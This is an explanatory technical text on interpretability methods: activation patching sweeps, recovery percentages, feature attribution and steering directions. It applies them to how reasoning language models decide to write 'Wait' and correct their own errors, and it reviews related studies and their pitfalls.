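Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the activations immediately before "Wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns to express activations as weighted sums of a few directions from a large set. Theirs had 32,768 directions and covered both the reasoning model and its base model at layer 15. Each direction is a candidate feature, and its weight is the feature's strength.

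Most of these features have nothing to do with "wait". To find the ones that do, an experimenter could set each feature to zero in turn and measure how far the probability of "wait" falls, but this would take 32,769 runs for every text. The researchers estimated all the effects at once with a method that they call latent attribution patching:

1. Cut a chain of thought immediately before "wait".
2. Run the reasoning model on the text and add up the probabilities of the various spellings of "wait" as the next token. This total is M.
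3. Compute the gradient of M with respect to the residual-stream vector at the last token, which gives the rate at which M changes as each number in the vector increases.
4. For each feature, take the dot product of the gradient with the feature's direction, and multiply it by the feature's strength.
5. Average the results over 620 texts and rank the features.

The estimated contribution of feature j is fⱼ × (vⱼ · ∇M), where fⱼ is its strength and vⱼ its direction. Suppose the gradient ∇M is (0.05, 0.10) in a two-dimensional example. A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2 contributes 2 × (0.03 + 0.08) = 0.22, so removing it should lower the probability of "wait" by about 22 percentage points. A feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) and strength 1 contributes 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so it slightly suppresses the word.

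The estimate treats M as linear, which is inaccurate when M is a probability. If "wait" has a probability of 99% and removing a feature lowers its logit by 5, the true probability falls to about 40%. The estimate would predict a fall of only 5 points, because the probability curve is almost flat near 99%. Using the logit as M would avoid this problem. Whatever the choice of M, it is wise to remove the highest-ranked features one at a time and compare the real effects with the estimates.

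Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most. Those that raised it were mainly active during backtracking, on words such as "wait" and "But". Strengthening them often made the model output only strings of "wait", so many of them may do little more than make that word more likely. The features that lowered the probability were more varied. One was active on the full stop at the end of a stretch of reasoning, and another on final answers.

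The researchers then steered the model with each feature while it looked for three prime numbers that sum to 100. They show four features, three of them from the group that lowers the probability of "wait". Depending on the feature, the model went back to its initial approach, recalled loosely related facts or kept repeating that it did not know. One feature made the model wrap up when the feature was strong and look for another possibility when the feature was weak. If features that suppress "wait" can also make a model start over, the logit of "wait" could fall just as the model begins to reconsider. However, this evidence comes from a single prompt, and some of the steered continuations still opened with "Wait".

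A test on 100 MATH-500 problems gave little sign that these features improve reasoning. Without steering, the model solved 81 of the problems. When the researchers strengthened the same four features one at a time for the first 100 tokens, it solved 84, 81 and 79 with the three that suppress "wait" and only 61 with the one that promotes it. All four made the answers longer, by 21% to 45%. The researchers had also chosen their texts because "wait" came next, without requiring an earlier error. Like the backtracking direction of Ward and colleagues, these features are therefore evidence of what leads the model to write "wait", and only indirect evidence of how it detects errors.

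### Outputs to measure beside the word

A planted error makes more direct measures possible, because the experimenter knows both the wrong value and the right one. After a patch, the experimenter can let the model generate a few sentences, or a full solution, and check what becomes of the number. For the pair that ends in 408 or 418, the useful outputs are these:

| Output | What it captures | How it can mislead |
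|---|---|---|
| Logit of self-correction words, minus that of words like "So" | The immediate push towards a revision | Misses corrections in other words |
| A marker within two sentences, in both traces | d′ and the criterion | Counts checks that change nothing |
| 418 replaced by 408 | An actual repair | Depends on the model's arithmetic as well as on detection |
| 408 used later without comment | A silent bypass | The number may appear for another reason |
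| 408 left unchanged in the error-free trace | Whether the patch causes false corrections | A model that never revises also passes |
| Correct final answer | Full recovery | Later steps can fail for unrelated reasons |

Replacement of the wrong value is probably the most important addition, because that is what "Wait" is supposed to indicate. It is also easier to find in matched traces, where a program can search for 408, than in the insertion test with "Next,", where the program had to work out from free text which quantity might have changed. Someone should still read a sample of the continuations, since a model may mention the right number and then keep using the wrong one.

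Using a language model to do this reading also carries risks. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, a panel of annotators labelled 60 sentences from the base model and from a late stage of RL-Zero training. According to their weighted labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One automated judge reversed the trend, putting the share at 26.0% for the base model and 12.9% for the later one. A second judge came close to the human figures, but without the human labels no one could have known which judge to trust.

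Generating text after every patch takes too much compute for a full scan. A reasonable compromise is to measure the logit for "Wait" at every layer and generate text at only some of them, including a few where the logit barely moved. If the model repairs more errors after a patch at one of the layers where the logit barely moved, that layer affects correction without affecting the word, and the logit scan missed it.

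## Patching each layer and reading the recovery percentage

With aligned pairs and an output to measure, an experimenter can look for the layers at which the model's state already contains the push towards "Wait". Researchers call this scan a sweep. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source trace and save the residual-stream vector at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the target trace and record the output, such as the logit of "Wait".
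3. Run it on the target trace again, but overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record the output.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other layer and position of interest, with only one patch in place at a time.

The weekend study used the error trace as the source and the error-free trace as the target. Each patched run therefore measured how strongly the error trace's state at one layer pushed the error-free run towards "Wait".

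"Patching layer 20" can mean overwriting either the vector that enters the layer or the one that leaves it. Some researchers also count layers from zero, so two studies may use the same number for neighbouring sites. Below, a layer's number refers to the vector that leaves it. Many sweeps skip layers to save compute. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from damaged prompts, patches every fifth layer plus the second-to-last. That spacing can show a broad rise in recovery but cannot distinguish layer 20 from layer 18.

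Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching whole residual-stream vectors first, as this sweep does, and then individual attention and MLP outputs. The last step is path patching, in which a patch affects only one chosen later component instead of everything downstream.

### The recovery percentage

To compare patches across pairs, experimenters express each effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

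recovery = (patched output − target output) / (source output − target output) × 100%

Suppose the logit of "Wait" is −1 at the end of the error-free trace and 5 at the end of the error trace, a gap of 6. Patches at an early, a middle and a late layer raise the logit to 0.2, 3.2 and 4.4. They close 1.2, 4.2 and 5.4 units of the gap, so their recovery percentages are 20%, 70% and 90%. At 0% the patched run has the same "Wait" logit as the error-free trace, and at 100% it has the same logit as the error trace.

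The recovery percentage depends on which output is measured. The table below uses the same invented patches but adds two other measures. It assumes that the exponentiated logits of all other tokens sum to e⁴ in every run, and that "So" has a logit of 3.5.

| Run | Logit of "Wait" | Recovery by logit | Probability of "Wait" | Recovery by probability | "Wait" outranks "So" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
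| Error-free trace | −1 | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | No |
| Early patch | 0.2 | 20% | 2.2% | 2% | No |
| Middle patch | 3.2 | 70% | 31% | 42% | No |
| Late patch | 4.4 | 90% | 60% | 82% | Yes |
| Error trace | 5 | 100% | 73% | 100% | Yes |

Most of the change in the logit is present at the middle layer. Measuring probability instead makes the early patch look irrelevant and the change appear to happen in a later layer. The yes-or-no measure attributes the whole change to the late layer, although that layer added only 1.2 units. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem with threshold-based measures, and prefer measures that vary smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logits.

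Measuring recovery by probability can also hide sites that suppress the behaviour. A patch that lowers the logit of "Wait" from −1 to −4 has a recovery of −50% by logit but only about −1% by probability, because the probability was already close to zero. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 small. When the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", two of its attention heads lower the logit of the right name, "Mary". When the researchers swapped a name to create the second prompt, they detected both heads using logit difference but only one using probability, because the right name's probability was only 0.03 before the patch and could hardly fall further.

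Measuring the effect of patching by probability instead of logit difference can also make one token position seem dominant. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

A logit difference can also show recovery when a patch has only damaged the model. Suppose the logit of "Wait" minus that of "So" is −4 in the error-free trace and 2 in the error trace. A patch that damages the model so that it favours neither word brings the difference to 0. The formula then gives (0 + 4) / 6, or 67% recovery, with no error signal involved. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also checking the individual logits and computing several measures for every patch, which takes almost no extra compute once the run is done. *How do LLMs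 Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) follows this approach and applies the recovery formula separately to a logit difference, the model's stated confidence, and how often its first token changes.

### Which direction tests what

Patching a site's state from the error trace into the error-free trace tests whether that state is sufficient to produce self-correction. The reverse patch tests whether that state is necessary.

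The weekend study uses the labels "clean" and "corrupted" differently from Heimersheim and Nanda. In their scheme, the clean input is the one that brings out the behaviour under study, so patching from clean to corrupted tests sufficiency and patching from corrupted to clean tests necessity. The weekend study instead calls a trace clean if it contains no mistake, so self-correction, the behaviour under study, occurs in the corrupted trace. Its sweep from corrupted to clean therefore tests sufficiency, not necessity as Heimersheim and Nanda's labels would suggest.

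The two directions can give different answers about the same component. Imagine that the error trace sets off two internal signals, and that the model either needs both to write "Wait" or can do with one:

| How the signals combine | One signal patched into the error-free trace | One signal removed from the error trace |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | "Wait" stays unlikely | "Wait" becomes unlikely |
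| Either is enough | "Wait" becomes likely | "Wait" stays likely |

An experimenter who tests only sufficiency will miss two signals that are both needed, and one who tests only necessity will miss two signals when either is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real networks contain both arrangements. For example, a later attention head may depend on an earlier one, and some heads take over when an experimenter disables another. In one study they cite, the remaining components made up for about 70% of what the disabled one had contributed, so a component that adds 1 unit to the logit would appear to add only 0.3.

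If both signals have reached the full stop, the whole residual-stream vector there carries both, so this problem is less serious for a layer sweep than for a search among individual heads. It still matters across positions. A high recovery percentage at the full stop shows that the state there can produce "Wait" in an otherwise error-free run, but it doesn't rule out a second route from the altered number to the same result.

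### How the edit and the width of the patch matter

Swapping a word and adding noise to it can give different locations. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as the swap did. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the swap gave more concentrated effects. To look for a reason for such differences, they studied the John-and-Mary task. In ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it 58% of their attention on average. With noise on the repeated name, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that normally guide them brought back the full logit difference after a swap (104% recovery) but less than half of it after noise (49%). The noise had apparently disrupted parts of the mechanism that the patch did not repair.

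The result also depends on which token the experimenter changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three name-copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with nearly every version of the method. In the multiplication example, an experimenter could change the total, 408, or the product before it, 68. The two edits may well give different curves because they change different information, and an experimenter can learn little about one edit from a sweep based only on the other.

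Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together because each has a small effect alone. In GPT-2 XL, patching 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLPs at once gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Such a peak measures the combined effect of the whole group of layers, and Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

Later work extends the warning from single patches to whole circuits, the sets of components proposed to explain a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the resulting scores changed a great deal with seemingly insignificant details of how researchers disabled the rest of the model. They conclude that the scores reflect the researchers' choices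 as well as the circuit.

### What the curve must do

The network's structure determines some points on a recovery curve, regardless of what the model has learned. These points are useful for checking the code and for deciding which parts of the curve are evidence.

Suppose a patch replaces the vectors at all positions after some layer with those from the source run. The later layers depend only on those vectors, so the rest of the run is identical to the source run. Recovery is therefore 100% at every layer, and the recovery curve can't be used to locate the features.

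Patching only the final position gives 0% recovery before the first layer, because both traces end in the same full stop at the same position and their vectors there are identical. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token logits from this vector alone, so the patch reproduces the source output exactly and recovery is 100%. Recovery must rise between these two points, though not necessarily steadily.

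Patching the altered digit gives the opposite pattern. A patch before the first layer turns the target trace into the source trace, so recovery is 100%. After the last layer, no information can pass from that position to the full stop, so recovery is 0%.

| Vectors replaced | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 100% | 100% |
| Positions before the altered digit | 0% | 0% |
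| The altered digit only | 100% | 0% |
| The final position only | 0% | 100% |
| Any position, with the target run's own vectors | 0% | 0% |

The rows for all positions, for positions before the digit, and for the target's own vectors also hold at every layer in between. If a sweep differs from any of these values by more than rounding error, the traces are misaligned or the code is wrong.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) ran two of these controls in a study of how audio-language models use tone of voice. Patching the answer position at an early layer had almost no effect, while patching all positions at a later layer moved the output inconsistently and sometimes in the wrong direction. The paper says the second result is expected when a patch replaces many token states. With two aligned text traces, though, it would be a sign of a fault, because a complete patch has to reproduce the source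 run. The paper takes the first result to show that swapping hidden states does not move the output in general, but the result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If two inputs end in the same tokens, their early-layer vectors at the end barely differ, so swapping them changes almost nothing.

A random change of the same size is a better control for damage. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compares its patches with random vectors of equal length. If the real patch at layer 20 raises the logit of "Wait" and an equally large random change does not, the increase is unlikely to come from damage alone.

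### Arrival and computation

The end points of the final-position curve are fixed, so only the location and shape of the rise are informative. They show at which layers the information that distinguishes the traces reaches the full stop, but not where the model detected the error, as two imaginary models illustrate.

- Model A compares 418 with the correct total at the position of the number, in layer 8. In layer 18, an attention head copies the verdict "wrong" to the full stop.
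- Model B does no checking at the number. In layer 18, a head copies the number 418 itself to the full stop, and an MLP in layer 22 compares it with the correct total there.

Both models give 0% recovery up to layer 17 and 100% from layer 18 on, although detection happens ten layers before this rise in model A and four layers after it in model B. Recovery in model B reaches 100% before the detection layer because the patch supplies the wrong number, and later layers of the patched run then detect the error. Patching the altered digit does not distinguish the models either, since recovery falls from 100% to 0% at layer 18 in both.

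An experimenter could distinguish Model A from Model B by inserting the layer-18 vector into a different trace in which 418 is correct. Model A would still tend to write "Wait", because the vector already encodes the judgment that there is an error. Model B should not, because it would compare 418 with a total of 418.

A small model with a fully known task shows what arrival looks like in practice. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer network on short calculations with three inputs. The network multiplies the first two inputs and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third input and adds 1, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16. The model produces six internal "thought" vectors before answering, instead of writing out its steps.

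When the researchers changed the third input, patching the thought positions recovered 0% of the accuracy at every layer, while patching the answer position after layer 2 recovered 100%. Attention heads had copied the third input from the prompt to the answer position, bypassing the thoughts.

The pattern was different when the researchers changed the second input. Recovery was 100% after layer 2 when they patched the marker just before the thoughts, about 80% for the first thought, about 70% for the second in the earlier layers, and 0% for the later thoughts. Yet they could read the intermediate result from all six thoughts, so a site can contain the information even when patching it recovers nothing. When they patched a later thought, the model could presumably still read the wrong value from the earlier ones, which the patch left unchanged.

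### The sweep in the weekend study

The weekend study plotted the share of the logit gap recovered at each of the 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Patching layer 20 closed most of the gap, and the rest closed over the following layers. The write-up shows the curve but doesn't give exact values.

The paper does not specify the patched position, but the recovery curve indicates that it was the final one. Patching all positions would have given 100% recovery at every layer, whereas the reported recovery becomes complete only at the end of the network, as it does when only the final position is patched. The result is therefore best read as applying to the full stop or line break where the trace was cut.

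On that reading, the gap has to be fully closed after layer 28 whatever the model does, so the finding is that most of it was already closed after layer 20. By then, the state at the end of the sentence contained most of what the model needs to favour "Wait", which supports the second and third links of the claim. As models A and B show, this result does not establish that error detection happens in layer 20.

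The author interprets the increase after layer 20 as refinement by later layers. The patch limits what this refinement can be, because it makes the vector at the final position identical to the one in the error trace, so a later MLP at that position cannot cause a shortfall by itself. Only attention can, because heads in layers 21 to 28 still read the earlier positions of the error-free trace. The missing part of the effect must involve information that these heads bring in from the altered number or the words after it. Later heads were therefore still transferring the signal after layer 20, and the full stop at layer 20 was not its only route.

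Averaging can also produce a gradual curve. If the signal arrives at layer 16 in half of the pairs and at layer 24 in the other half, each pair's curve has a sharp step, but the average stays at 50% between the two layers and looks like a process in stages. Plotting a few dozen individual curves, or the distribution of the layer at which each first passes 50%, would distinguish this effect from a process that is gradual within each pair.

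Layer 20 was a practical choice. The recovery percentage keeps rising with depth, so layer 27's higher percentage doesn't make it more interesting than layer 20. An experimenter wants a layer late enough to contain the signal but early enough that the remaining layers still have processing to do. Several neighbouring layers would probably also have qualified, so other studies of the same model may choose a different one.

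### How the percentages mislead

Averaging recovery percentages across pairs gives great weight to pairs with small gaps. If a patch closes 4.2 of a gap of 6 in one pair, and raises the logit by 1.5 in another pair with a gap of only 0.5, the recovery percentages are 70% and 300%, which average 185%. Dividing the total increase by the total gap gives (4.2 + 1.5) / (6 + 0.5), or 88%. The average makes the patch appear to overshoot by a wide margin, but only because the second pair had almost nothing to recover.

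The weekend study's filter avoids this problem by requiring a gap above 3. Other studies have similar rules. In one task, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* dropped 27 of 256 pairs because their gaps were too small. Pooling instead keeps all the pairs but gives more weight to those with large gaps. If the two figures differ much, the experimenter should show the distribution.

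Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, instead report how often the patched model still ranks the right passage above the wrong one. Their models score how likely two passages are to have the same author, and some scores are so close together that tiny changes produced enormous recovery percentages. The equivalent here would be the share of error-free traces in which a patch makes "Wait" more likely than "So". This measure is robust to small gaps, but like any threshold, it misses a patch that closes most of the gap without changing the ranking.

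Recovery can exceed 100% or fall below 0% without there being a mistake. Suppose the state at layer 20 raises the logit of "Wait" by 7, and later heads that read the altered number lower it by 1. The gap between the traces is then 6. In the patched run, those heads read the correct number and do not lower the logit, so recovery is 7/6, or 117%. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same effect for circuits that leave out the components working against the behaviour, which can appear to recover more than the full effect. A negative value means that the patch moves the output away from the source run. If it persists, it is worth investigating because it may point to a component that suppresses self-correction.

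Picking the best site out of many also inflates its score. If no layer had any effect and each measured percentage had a standard error of 5 points, the highest of 28 independent values would average about 10%. If the sweep also covered 200 positions, it would have 5,600 sites, and the highest value would average more than 18%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it. An experimenter can avoid it by choosing the site using one set of problems and reporting its recovery on another.

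*Where's the Plan?* (2026), which studies whether models prepare a rhyme in advance, shows why a peak needs an error bar. It patched Qwen3 models at each layer, using five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. At the last word of the first line, the best layer had an effect of 0.74 in the 32-billion-parameter model, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.93. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.48, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.72, which is much wider relative to the peak. In the two smallest models, the interval at the best layer nearly included zero, which a plot without intervals would not have shown.

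Many of the weekend study's pairs share a problem, so a confidence interval for its curve should come from resampling whole problems rather than single pairs.

### Two sweeps without a decisive layer

Two sweeps from 2026 found no single layer that accounted for the effect, but comparing their results with the values that a valid patch must produce casts doubt on both. If the results held, they would suggest that judgements about right and wrong are spread across the network, which would count against a localized error detector.

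In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave language models 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport rules, each followed by a right or a wrong one-token answer. Marín then patched the input to each layer from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run and measured how much the right token's logit recovered. LLaMA-2 13B averaged about 0% recovery at every depth. Mistral 7B averaged 16% to 23%, depending on depth, with a standard deviation of nearly 100 points. StableLM-2 1.6B showed at least 100% recovery at every layer, including the first, and reached 138% on one group of questions.

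Marín treated the StableLM-2 result as an error. The code had apparently saved vectors from the wrong place, so each patch inserted information from near the end of the network. The paper excludes this model and reports a null result for the other two. It also describes how, in a widely used library, the option that returns a model's internal vectors can interfere with patching code and silently produce invalid numbers.

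The suspicion was justified, but the paper's argument that a valid patch cannot recover the answer at the first layer does not hold in this design. The two runs differ only in the last token, which is the answer itself. Replacing the vector at that token makes every position match the right-answer run, so recovery must be exactly 100% at every layer and for every question. StableLM-2 still fails this test because its values exceeded 100% and varied widely. LLaMA-2 and Mistral fail it by more, and their low recovery probably means that the patch missed the answer token or did not work as described, so it is poor evidence that the signal is distributed.

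Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, studied why the same Qwen3 model sometimes follows a program-checkable instruction, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words, only with its thinking mode on or only with it off. For each case where the two modes differed, a patching sweep copied the prompt's activations from the successful run into the failing one, let the model write a new answer, and checked whether it followed the instruction. This gives a success rate rather than a recovery percentage.

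The average success rate was between 32% and 58% for instructions about exact form, depending on model size, and between 14% and 40% for instructions that require planning. The difference between the two groups hardly changed with depth, and the success rates for patching attention outputs and MLP outputs differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The paper concludes that the result is "not evidence for a single decisive layer or component".

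A simpler explanation for this uniformity is that the patch had no effect at any layer. The thinking-off prompt is the thinking-on prompt with an empty thinking block added at the end. The sweep patched positions only up to the length of the shorter prompt, where the two prompts are identical. Since each position depends only on itself and earlier ones, the saved activations should equal the ones they replaced, apart from rounding.

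Small rounding differences may have changed some of the answers, because a single different word early in a long answer can alter everything after it. In cases where at least one patch succeeded, on average more than three-quarters of all patches did, which is consistent with the choice of patched site mattering little. One could test this directly by overwriting the failing run's activations with its own, generating the answer again, and counting how often it passes. If that rate is close to the reported ones, the flat curve reflects the instability of long answers rather than a signal spread over all layers.

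## Reducing a layer to one direction and intervening on it

Patching layer 20 replaces several thousand numbers at once, so it cannot show whether a single feature carries the push towards "Wait". To find out, the experimenter computes one candidate direction from the trace pairs and then changes activations only along it. The weekend study used the simplest method, a difference in means:

1. Record the layer-20 residual-stream vector h at the last token of every trace.
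2. Average these vectors over the error traces and over the error-free traces, and subtract: m = mean(h_error) − mean(h_error-free).
3. Divide m by its length to get a unit vector, v = m / ‖m‖.

The projection of an activation h onto this direction is v · h. Because every error trace has an error-free partner, m is also the average difference within pairs, so whatever the partners share, such as the problem and the length of the text, cancels out.

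An experimenter can then intervene along v in three ways. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1) in the error-free trace and (9, 2) in the error trace, the projections onto v are 2 and 7.

| Intervention | New activation | Error-free trace, (2, 1) | Error trace, (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection patch from the error trace | h + (v · h_source − v · h) v | (5, 5) | (9, 2) |
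| Steering with strength α = 5 | h + α v | (5, 5) | (12, 6) |
| Clamping at c = 7 | h + (c − v · h) v | (5, 5) | (9, 2) |

All three turn (2, 1) into (5, 5), which has the error trace's projection of 7 but keeps the rest of the error-free vector. Steering also raises the error trace's projection by 5, so the two traces stay as far apart as before, whereas clamping gives both traces the same projection.

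In the weekend study, patching only the projection at layer 20 from the error traces into the error-free ones recovered most of the logit gap. This result should be compared with the recovery from patching the whole vector at the same layer. If the whole vector recovered 80% and the projection 60%, the direction would account for three-quarters of the whole-vector recovery.

### Holding the direction high or low

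A projection patch affects one next-token prediction. To see the direction's effect over a longer stretch, the weekend study clamped the projection to a high or low value, only at layer 20, while the model generated its chain of thought. The high value was roughly the average projection in the error traces, and the low value was roughly the average in the error-free traces.

The model doubted correct work when the direction was set to the high value and overlooked mistakes when it was set to the low value. Both effects also appeared outside mathematics. For example, at the low value, the model did not correct a text that gave Tokyo as the capital of France.

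The study gives individual examples and no success rates, so its results show that the intervention can work but not how often. Random noise could more easily explain the examples of unfounded doubt than the missed mistakes, because noise also made models more likely to write "Wait" in Ward and colleagues' experiments. Noise would have to have the opposite effect to explain why a model stops correcting itself.

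Counting the responses to both versions of each pair would make the result much stronger, because steering against the direction could make the model write "Wait" less often without changing d′. Clamping is a sharper test because it removes the difference between the traces along v. If the model relies on that difference alone, d′ should fall to nearly zero at any clamp value. Rates of 12% and 10% for the two versions would fit this prediction. If d′ stays well above zero, the model can also distinguish errors in some other way.

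Clamping also creates an unusual state, even though both values occur naturally. The study took those values from the ends of sentences and imposed them on every token it intervened on, but in ordinary text the projection varies between tokens. The weekend study found that it was high at the altered number and just after it, and then weakened. Clamping therefore cannot show whether the model depends on the signal at the wrong number, at the full stop or at both.

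### The direct path to the word

The direction could raise the probability of "Wait" even if it has nothing to do with detecting errors. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of that token's output vector with the final, normalised residual stream. The residual stream carries additions forward, so if v points partly towards the output vector of "Wait", adding v raises that token's logit even when no later layer uses the change.

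The weekend study found that v does point partly towards the output vectors of "Wait", "But" and similar words. The size of this direct effect is approximately

direct effect = a (u · v) / s

where a is the change in the projection, u is the output vector of "Wait", and s is the factor by which the final normalisation shrinks the residual stream. With invented values of a = 30, u · v = 0.1 and s = 5, the direct effect is 0.6. If the patch raises the logit by 4 in total, the direct path accounts for 15% of the increase.

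An experimenter can separate the two effects with three runs:

1. Run the model on the error-free trace and save the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs after layer 20.
2. Apply the projection patch and let the later layers respond as usual. The rise in the logit is the total effect.
3. Apply the same patch, but hold the later heads and MLPs at their saved outputs. Any remaining rise is the direct effect.

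The indirect effect, which passes through later components, is the total effect minus the direct effect. In the weekend study, most of the total effect was indirect, though the direct effect was not negligible. The study also found that patching the direction had less effect after layer 20. This also suggests an indirect effect, because the residual stream would carry a purely direct effect to the end, so adding the same amount at any layer would have about the same effect. But it is weaker evidence, because the amount that patching adds depends on the difference in projection between the traces, which may also change from layer to layer.

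Preliminary path patching suggested that the direction acts mainly through the gates of later MLPs, which control how strongly each MLP's internal units respond. The author suggests that these MLPs might determine whether the current token is a good place to interrupt. When the author raised the direction beyond its normal range, the model broke off ungrammatically in the middle of sentences. This would make sense if the direction carries the reason to interrupt and the later MLPs normally control the timing, but the author describes the evidence as weak.

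An indirect effect can still be specific to the word. For example, a single MLP unit at layer 23 could read v and write the output vector of "Wait". Nearly all of the effect would then be indirect, even though the mechanism only produces that one word.

The author gives two reasons to doubt such a narrow mechanism. First, most natural self-corrections begin with "Wait", so a general correction mechanism would also mainly affect that word. Second, when the direction was low, the model failed to correct the mistake instead of opening the correction with another word. The first reason explains the results, but a narrow mechanism would produce the same ones. The second is better evidence, but Tsui's insertion experiments suggest that "Wait" may itself start the check, so a model that doesn't produce the word may fail to make the correction as a result.

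Two experiments could distinguish these possibilities. One holds the activation along the direction high but bans all self-correction tokens, to test whether the model starts to revise its work using different words. The other holds the activation low and inserts "Wait" by hand after a mistake. If the model then repairs the mistake as often as usual, the direction mainly controls the word. If it still misses the mistake, the direction probably affects something the model needs to check its work.

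### The subspace illusion

A projection patch can change the output even when the whole-vector patch does not. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and the output equals y. The source run has the activation (2, 0) and the target run has (0, 0). Replacing the target's whole activation with the source's gives (2, 0), so the output stays at 0.

Suppose we now patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's projection onto v is √2 and the target's is 0, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), and the output rises to 1. The difference in x between the two runs has changed y, even though y was the same in both.

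Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call x causally disconnected because the output does not depend on it, and y dormant because it could change the output but does not vary between the runs. Patching a direction has an effect only if the direction both differs between the runs and influences the output. The direction (1, 1)/√2 differs between the runs because it includes x, and influences the output because it includes y.

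They demonstrated the problem in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary sentences. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output, to try to make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The percentages below give the reduction in the model's preference for the right name, and 100% means no preference remains.

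| Site | Whole vector | Trained direction | Trained direction without the ignored part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Inside the MLP, the trained direction had a large effect, although patching the whole vector had almost none. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output. This part can be large because the MLP reduces 3,072 internal numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The researchers found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

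The residual stream was less vulnerable. Makelov and colleagues could not find a part of it that had no influence on later components, so for the last column they removed only the part that had no influence on the three name-copying heads. The effect hardly changed. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and using other tests besides the change in output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about the geometry of a network's representations. They also argue that the MLP patch failed to find anything relevant, because it made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of nearly half the logit difference still matters, because several components may contribute to the same decision.

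Another objection uses a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, its three internal numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the direction (0, 0, 1), which is the third number, as genuinely carrying the signal, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory. Wu and colleagues removed the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched an input of 1 with an input of 5 along this shorter vector, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the genuine direction.

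That result depends on the vector's length. Rescaled to length 1, the remaining vector is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives the full output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the objection in this example, although Wu and colleagues state that it would strengthen their objection. But the illusory direction leaves the same rescaled vector and also gives 5, so the test cannot separate genuine from illusory directions in the toy network. The network has a single output number, so removing the part that doesn't affect the output always leaves the one direction that does. An MLP with 768 outputs does not have this limitation.

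Part of the dispute is about what an intervention should explain. As Wu and colleagues argue, a direction that can control the output is a real property of the network. But the claim that a model has an error-detection feature is about what triggers "Wait" when nobody intervenes, so the patch's effect would be misleading evidence if it came through a pathway that only the patch activates.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace much of the problem to how researchers choose the direction. They prove that the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole vector when the output responds approximately linearly. In the two-number example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers the output by 1, which cancels the rise of 1 along (1, 1)/√2. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the remaining directions move the output the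 opposite way.

Training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared trained directions with whole-vector patches at 18,221 sites in six small language models, and the trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. When they instead trained directions to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

### What a difference in means can hide

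The weekend study computed its direction in the residual stream, without optimizing for a large effect. Both choices reduce the risk of an illusion, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own projection patches for the same two reasons. In the two-number example, a difference in means would give the direction (1, 0), and patching along it would correctly leave the output at 0. For any single pair, patching along the difference between the two activations is the same as patching the whole vector.

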